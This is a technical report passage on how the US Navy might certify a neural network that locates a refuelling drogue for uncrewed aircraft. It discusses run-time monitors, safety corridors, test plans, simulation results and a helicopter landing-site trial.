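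Auto GCAS has the strongest operational record of these systems, although it monitors a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues give the system's reliability as 98 percent, while Hook and colleagues write that such systems may prevent up to 98 percent of accidents in which a military pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground. That would greatly benefit F-16 pilots, but a drogue monitor that missed 2 percent of dangerous errors would miss them at 20 times the rate that the illustrative budget allows.

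## Aerial refuelling: the Navy's worked case

To work out how to clear a learned component for fleet use, naval engineers use the standing example of an uncrewed aircraft that takes fuel from a tanker's drogue with no human in or on the loop. Costello and Xu want the Navy to certify this one behaviour before trying to certify a whole autonomous aircraft, so that NAVAIR's specialists can get used to autonomy on a limited problem.

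### The last twenty feet

The US Air Force refuels its aircraft with a rigid boom, which an operator in the tanker plugs into the receiving aircraft. The Navy's tankers trail a hose with a drogue at the end, and the pilot of the receiving aircraft does all the precise flying. The drogue has a socket 8 inches across at its centre, called the *coupler*. The pilot has to place the tip of the aircraft's probe within 4 inches of the coupler's centre. Farther out, the tip may hit the drogue itself and is unlikely to connect properly.

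The approach starts from the *pre-contact position*, 5 to 20 feet behind the drogue. After contact, the receiver pushes the drogue about 10 feet towards the tanker, which lets the fuel flow. An F/A-18 tanker trails 43 feet of hose, and Costello and Xu assume the drogue hangs 42 feet behind the refuelling pod and 5 feet below it. During fuelling, the tip of the probe is therefore about 32 feet from the pod. Turbulence shakes the drogue, and the air pushed ahead of the receiver can shove it aside just before contact. Navy pilots must keep their refuelling practice up to date before they cross an ocean.

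The two demonstrations that flew under interim clearances solved most of this problem. In 2006 NASA and DARPA used an F/A-18 as a stand-in for an uncrewed aircraft, as Lyon notes, and steered it to the drogue with differential satellite positioning, in which two aircraft compare their satellite measurements over a data link to cancel most of the errors they share. The X-47B, an uncrewed jet, took fuel in 2015. Aircraft can hold formation on a tanker this way, but a drogue carries no satellite receiver, so something else has to find it. Both programmes kept a person in or on the loop, partly to check that the aircraft had identified the drogue and was tracking it correctly, which is the part of the work the network would take over.

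### The 2021 summit

At the June 2021 summit, officials from the Navy, Air Force, Army, NASA and FAA worked through the task with engineers from Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Aurora Flight Sciences. The government usually discusses such matters with one company at a time. Costello and Adams report that participants used a generic receiving aircraft so that competitors could speak openly. As a result, nobody examined how the network would interact with a particular airframe.

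The group agreed on this sequence:

1. Conventional guidance, using differential satellite positioning, brings the aircraft to the pre-contact position.
2. The camera and its network locate the drogue, and the aircraft's management computer steers the probe into it.
3. After contact, the aircraft returns to satellite positioning, pushes the drogue in and holds its place while it takes on fuel.
4. It brings the drogue back to the contact point and backs away.

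The network therefore guides the aircraft for no more than about 20 feet. Throughout the sequence, a conventional run-time monitor tracks both aircraft by satellite positioning and enforces two boundaries. The *keep-out zone* is a volume around the tanker that the receiver may not enter. The *corridor of autonomy* is a volume behind the tanker, and the receiver may act on the network's output only while inside it. Because the monitor uses satellite positioning rather than the network's camera, low sun that confuses the camera does not affect the monitor.

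Participants at the summit considered the corridor the key to a permanent clearance, which would list the corridor as part of the approved flight envelope. According to Costello and Xu, NAVAIR's specialists could then establish only what a system will not do, rather than trying to establish what it will do in every condition, as they do now.

### What the corridor lets through

Costello and Xu define the corridor for an F/A-18 tanker as a cylinder with a radius of 5 feet, extending 10 feet in each direction from the ideal refuelling point. The vision system may accept a drogue only inside this cylinder, so the aircraft ignores the result if the network mistakes the tanker's exhaust nozzles for a drogue. They assume the receiver can locate a point relative to the tanker to within 4 inches. An error of that size hardly matters at the edge of a corridor 10 feet wide, but it would use up the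 whole tolerance for contact.

The corridor is also far too wide to protect the contact. The network could place the drogue 3 feet to one side of its true position, and its estimate could still fall inside the cylinder. Costello and Xu therefore add a second boundary, called the *cone of happiness*. It starts at the edge of the coupler and widens towards the receiver, so the probe has more room for error 10 feet from the coupler than 5 inches from it. If the probe's tip leaves the cone, the aircraft slows and returns to the pre-contact position. Flight tests would have to set the cone's dimensions.

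The cone can catch steering errors, such as when a gust pushes the probe off line. It is much less effective at catching position errors from the network, because the cone starts at the coupler position that the vision system supplies. If the network places the coupler a foot too far left, the cone also moves a foot left, and a probe heading for the rim appears centred. To catch this error, the monitor would need a second way of locating the drogue, and satellite positioning can't provide one.

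The two boundaries and the cone leave the network's mistakes with quite different results:

| What the network reports | How the safeguards respond | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No drogue | They have no position to check | The aircraft leaves without fuel |
| A drogue outside the corridor | The aircraft ignores it | No contact while the error lasts |
| A position that would lead the aircraft into the keep-out zone | The monitor orders a return to pre-contact | A retreat |
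| A wrong position inside the corridor | They may accept it | The probe misses or strikes the basket |

Once the monitor guards against collision with the tanker, the network's main remaining failure condition is "wrong drogue position inside the corridor, without warning". A hard strike could damage the basket or the probe, and a tanker with a damaged basket may be unable to refuel other aircraft.

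The severity of a simple miss depends on fuel. An aircraft that can still reach a runway or its ship has only lost some time. If it can't, the Navy may lose the aircraft, which would normally be catastrophic under MIL-STD-882E. Repeated attempts help less when the failures share a cause. Suppose an aircraft has fuel for three attempts and the network fails on 1 in 10. If the failures are independent, the aircraft will run out of attempts 1 time in 1,000. If low sun causes them and the sun stays where it is, the probability that all three attempts fail could be as high as 1 in 10. Refuelling early, while the aircraft still has enough fuel to divert, is cheaper than improving the network.

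Lyon expects some failures even after a thorough test programme. A cleared aircraft might fail to recognise the basket on its first day in the fleet and have to give up. Lyon compares this with a student pilot who passes the refuelling course and then fails to refuel on the first day of deployment, a risk that the Navy already accepts. The comparison is fair for a network that reports that it can't find the basket. It is less convincing when the network is wrong with high confidence, because a student who sees the probe drifting towards the rim can back off, but the network's output doesn't reveal the error.

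### The test plan of 2022

The 2021 summit recommended another meeting to break the task down further. Its sponsor, the National Airworthiness Council's working group on artificial intelligence, held a second summit in 2022. Jonathon Parry, a naval flight-test officer and lead author of the 2022 proceedings, also worked with Lyon on a test plan for the drogue network.

Under Lyon's plan, a team of about ten testers, tactics specialists and programme staff works with the contractor from the start. The team first writes down the operational design domain under six headings, such as environmental conditions, objects and operating limits, borrowed from a scheme that US road-safety regulators use for self-driving cars. The network then goes through formal analysis, simulation, laboratory tests with the real camera, flights on a substitute aircraft and flights on the intended one. Lyon wants several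 of these stages to overlap.

In simulation, the team draws a box around the true drogue in each image and compares it with the network's box. The score is the *intersection over union*, which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Lyon sets the pass mark at 0.95. For boxes of equal size, that allows a sideways shift of about 2.6 percent of their width, or 0.7 inches on a 27-inch drogue, which is much stricter than the 4 inches needed for contact.

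Because the test is strict, a box that is 1 inch off counts as a failure just as a box around an exhaust nozzle does, so the failure count mixes harmless errors with dangerous ones. The score also measures distance accuracy only indirectly. A perfectly centred box that is 2.5 percent too small in width and height still scores 0.95, yet a system that judges distance by apparent size would be about 6 inches out at 20 feet. Most importantly, the plan does not set a maximum rate of dangerous errors per refuelling attempt. Lyon suggests that the network should "ideally" identify the key objects 100 percent of the time, but acknowledges that nobody can have complete assurance that it will.

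Nobody can label the images fast enough to calculate scores during a flight, so the engineers can only note what they see and calculate the scores afterwards. The best idea in the plan is to fit the camera to crewed fighters and run the network in the background, similar to EASA's proposed shadow operations. The test programme would pay only for the installation. If 3,000 independent refuellings produced no dangerous error, the upper limit on the error rate would be 1 in 1,000. Someone would still have to establish where the drogue really was each time. Because the pilots would be steering, the recordings would also leave out the views that the network's own mistakes might lead to.

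Large gaps remain. Lyon assumes that the aircraft already has a proven run-time monitor and leaves testing the monitor to later research, although the argument that the aircraft will avoid a collision depends on it. The plan recommends formal methods without choosing one. Costello and Xu add emergencies, hardware malfunctions, sensor limitations and cyber intrusion to the cases engineers need to evaluate before fleet use. The working group still had to write the certification criteria, standards and methods of compliance.

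Two of the recommendations in Costello and Adams fit poorly with the rest. One is to provide for a human on the loop as an extra safeguard, although the summit had assumed there would be no such person. The other is to consider letting the network learn in service once engineers trust it, although each update would cast doubt on the earlier test evidence.

### Finding the drogue with one camera

A single camera is good at measuring direction and poorer at measuring distance. It can estimate distance from the drogue's apparent size:

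distance ≈ *f* × *D* / *w*

Here *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, *D* is the drogue's true diameter and *w* is its width in the image. With a focal length of 1,616 pixels and a drogue 1.1 metres across, the drogue is about 291 pixels wide at 20 feet. A one-pixel error in that width changes the estimated distance by about 2 centimetres, whereas a one-pixel error in the drogue's image position shifts its estimated sideways position by only 4 millimetres.

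The distance estimate is only as accurate as the value of *D*. Costello and Xu give the diameter of the F/A-18's refuelling drogue as 24 inches, and Lyon gives it as 27. A system set for a 27-inch drogue would overestimate every distance to a 24-inch one by an eighth, or 2.5 feet at 20 feet. More images would not reveal the error. The University of Maryland's *Aircraft May Refuel Themselves* describes a study by Ryan Lowe, Violet Mwaffo and Donald Costello of single-camera range estimation for uncrewed naval aircraft.

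A detector can get more information from an image by looking for several points on the drogue. *Real-Time Navigation for Drogue-Type Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2021) trained a detector on 8,746 images of a mock drogue carrying eight beacons. An algorithm then calculated the drogue's position and orientation from the beacons the detector found. The camera's mounting can also shift in flight, which introduces another error. Engineers have tried to remove that error by detecting the probe and the drogue in the same image and calculating the vector between them.

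A team of students and staff at the US Naval Academy trained a network to find a refuelling drogue using a camera fixed at the base of the probe. Both drogue and probe were representative of those in the fleet. In the laboratory, the team checked the network's measurements against a motion-capture system, which tracks objects with cameras around the room, and judged the errors small enough for the network to help steer a notional aircraft. The network also recognised the drogue outdoors against realistic backgrounds. These results are useful evidence that the measurement is feasible, but recognising the drogue outdoors is easier than measuring its position there, and the laboratory has no turbulence or tanker wake.

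Collecting enough varied images is difficult. Miller, Mccormick and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Neural Network Approach for Drogue Detection Using Laboratory-Chroma Key Images*, built a synthetic training set from photographs of refuelling equipment in front of a green screen. Software can replace the green background with a sky or a tanker, so one photograph can supply many training images. However, the drogue still appears in the laboratory's lighting. To train for low sun on the hose, the team would have to reproduce that light in the laboratory or collect images in flight.

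Parry, Costello and colleagues turned to how testers should plan and organise such evidence. Their framework, developed with Purdue University, breaks the main question about the vision system into parts that a tester can measure. They then use an operational design domain to choose the test conditions. They tried the framework on Naval Academy data with a model trained by the company Roboflow. They wanted a repeatable way to plan tests. With a good plan, testers can see that nobody has tested at dusk, but they still need attempts made at dusk to measure the failure rate in those conditions.

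### A full approach in simulation

*Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (Jang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates the whole approach rather than only finding the drogue. An F-14 closes on an Airbus tanker at 22,000 feet in calm air. The drogue is 1.1 metres across and swings randomly by about 10 centimetres in each direction. A network trained on 1,521 synthetic images finds the drogue's centre and four points on its rim, and a filter combines these with data from satellite positioning and the aircraft's own instruments. A controller then repeatedly plans the rest of the approach and carries out the first step of each plan.

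The controller reserves some of its margin for error in the estimated position. To measure this error, the team used *conformal prediction* on 481 estimates recorded during seven earlier approaches, which gave a box that should contain the true position 90 percent of the time. On one further flight, the box contained 716 of 790 true positions, or 90.6 percent.

The controller treats the basket as a target extending 0.389 metres to either side of its centre. It subtracts 0.118 metres for error in the estimated position and 0.267 metres for unpredictable motion of the drogue and the receiver. That leaves about 3 millimetres on either side, so the controller has to aim almost exactly at the centre.

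The team compared four versions of the controller over 50 approaches each, with the same random disturbances for all four. They called an approach "centred" if the probe crossed the plane of the basket within 0.30 metres of the basket's centre.

| Allowance reserved for | Centred | Median error | Error on the worst tenth, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34 of 50 | 0.231 m | 0.403 m |
| Estimated position | 38 of 50 | 0.230 m | 0.373 m |
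| Motion | 43 of 50 | 0.176 m | 0.304 m |
| Both | 45 of 50 | 0.175 m | 0.286 m |

The improvement from 34 to 45 is hard to attribute to chance. Most of it came from the allowance for motion. Adding the allowance for estimated position raised the count only from 43 to 45, and a difference of two approaches in 50 could well be chance. But the changes also made the aircraft's roll commands vary about twice as much, mostly in the final moments before contact.

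The 90 percent figure allows the true position to be outside the box for one estimate in ten, which is far short of a safety guarantee. The 790 positions also came from a single flight, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that samples from the same approach are not independent, which breaks an assumption behind the usual guarantee. They reduced the problem by keeping only a random tenth of the calibration samples from each run, which spreads the samples out in time, but the data still come from seven approaches.

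### Measured against a permanent clearance

The simulation's results look worse by the Navy's standard, which allows an error of 4 inches (0.10 metres) for contact. The best controller's median error was 7 inches (0.175 metres), so more than half of its approaches would have missed, including many that the team counted as centred.

But the two standards apply to different equipment and different moments:

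| | Simulation by Jang and colleagues | Refuelling from a Navy F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter of drogue | 1.1 m | 0.61 to 0.69 m |
| Accepted error | 0.30 m | About 0.10 m |
| Point of measurement | Probe crosses the plane of the basket | Probe meets the coupler |
| Air | Calm, with a randomly moving drogue | Whatever the clearance permits |
| Connection and fuel transfer | Not simulated | Required |

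Scaling the median error to a 24-inch basket would reduce it to about 0.10 metres, right at the Navy's 4-inch limit. This estimate is optimistic, because the aircraft's errors and the drogue's motion might not shrink with the basket. The laboratory studies are even harder to compare with that limit, because a network can measure the drogue accurately in an image while the aircraft fails to follow the drogue's movement.

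None of the naval papers gives a maximum failure probability for the drogue network. A rough one can be worked out from NAVAIR's target of one aircraft lost per 100,000 flight hours. If each flight lasts five hours and includes one refuelling attempt, the target allows one loss per 20,000 attempts from all causes. If refuelling is allotted a tenth of those losses, a share invented for this example, the limit is one loss per 200,000 attempts. A team relying on testing alone would need 600,000 independent attempts without a loss to show with 95 percent confidence that refuelling meets this limit.

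Five off-centre approaches in 50 give an upper limit of about 20 percent on the chance of an off-centre approach. Most such approaches would not destroy an aircraft, so dividing this limit by one in 200,000 would not show how far the technology has to go. Working that out also requires the probability that a bad approach leads to damage or loss, given the monitor, the remaining fuel and the chance to try again. Neither the simulation nor the laboratory studies measured that probability.

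### A helicopter that chose where to land

The Navy has some experience with autonomous aircraft flying beyond scripted tests. *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, by Costello, Jewell and Xu, examines flights of a UH-1 helicopter that picked its own landing sites. Aurora Flight Sciences had developed the system for the Office of Naval Research to carry supplies to Marines. It scanned the ground with a laser and applied programmed rules about clear space, slope and obstacles. A qualified pilot was always on board. The paper assesses whether the results would have earned the system a clearance under the Navy's usual test process.

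In six scripted flights in Virginia, the helicopter made 33 autonomous landings without a safety problem, more than the 25 that Costello and colleagues had set as the pass mark. The test team placed cases on the ground as obstacles and drove a golf cart into the landing area to make sure the helicopter would break off its approach. The statistical evidence is thin, because 33 clean trials give an upper limit of about 9 percent on the chance of an unsafe landing.

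The system then flew 15 times in the California desert, where Marines chose the delivery sites. It made 46 autonomous landings, including one in dust so thick that the pilot considered it a full brownout. But its rules treated any object 11 inches high as an obstacle, even shrubs and tumbleweeds that the rotor would have blown away. On one flight, the system classified the sandbags Marines had used to mark the landing spot as an obstruction and chose another place. On another, it could not find an acceptable site, and the pilot had to land manually to deliver water.

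None of the system's decisions would have caused an unsafe condition, but the senior officers who qualify helicopter commanders agreed unanimously that it did not meet their standard for making a pilot's decisions. The paper concludes that NAVAIR would not have cleared it. A poor choice of site is only an inconvenience when a pilot is on board to correct it, so the officers had a reason to apply a stricter test than airworthiness alone to an aircraft without one.

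The scripted flights revealed little about the problems that appeared in the desert. Similarly, a drogue network that performs well behind one tanker in good weather could perform poorly behind other tankers or in worse weather. Its faults would also be harder to diagnose than the helicopter's. Engineers could trace a rejected site to the 11-inch rule and change the number, but they would have no such rule to inspect if a drogue network rejected a wet basket.

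### Programmes that may need a clearance

The programme closest to this work is the advanced autonomous air-to-air refuelling system (A4RS). Clement, Mottino and Costello report in *Development Life Cycle for Using a DNN* (2024) that the Office of Naval Research has started the programme in partnership with NAVAIR.

A prototype of the MQ-25 Stingray, the Navy's uncrewed carrier-based tanker, passed fuel to a crewed F/A-18 in June 2021. As a tanker, the MQ-25 trails the drogue while the receiving aircraft does the precise flying, so it doesn't need a network to find the drogue. Lyon's plan reverses the roles, with the MQ-25 as a notional receiver behind an F/A-18.

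Uncrewed fighters have a stronger need to receive fuel. Lyon expects enemy weapons to force aircraft to operate over longer distances than uncrewed aircraft can now fly without refuelling. The Navy's planned carrier-based uncrewed fighters, called collaborative combat aircraft, were still in concept design in 2025. Older uncrewed aircraft offer little precedent. Costello and Adams describe the MQ-4C patrol aircraft and the MQ-8 helicopter as following planned routes by fixed rules under an operator's supervision. If an MQ-8 lost its data link, it flew to a planned point and landed without assessing the site.

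As of December 2026, no learned flight-critical function is publicly known to hold a permanent naval flight clearance. Costello and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the Navy had no approved process for clearing autonomous behaviour because no programme had ever required one. An uncrewed fighter would require such a process if it had to refuel beyond the range of its operator's data link.
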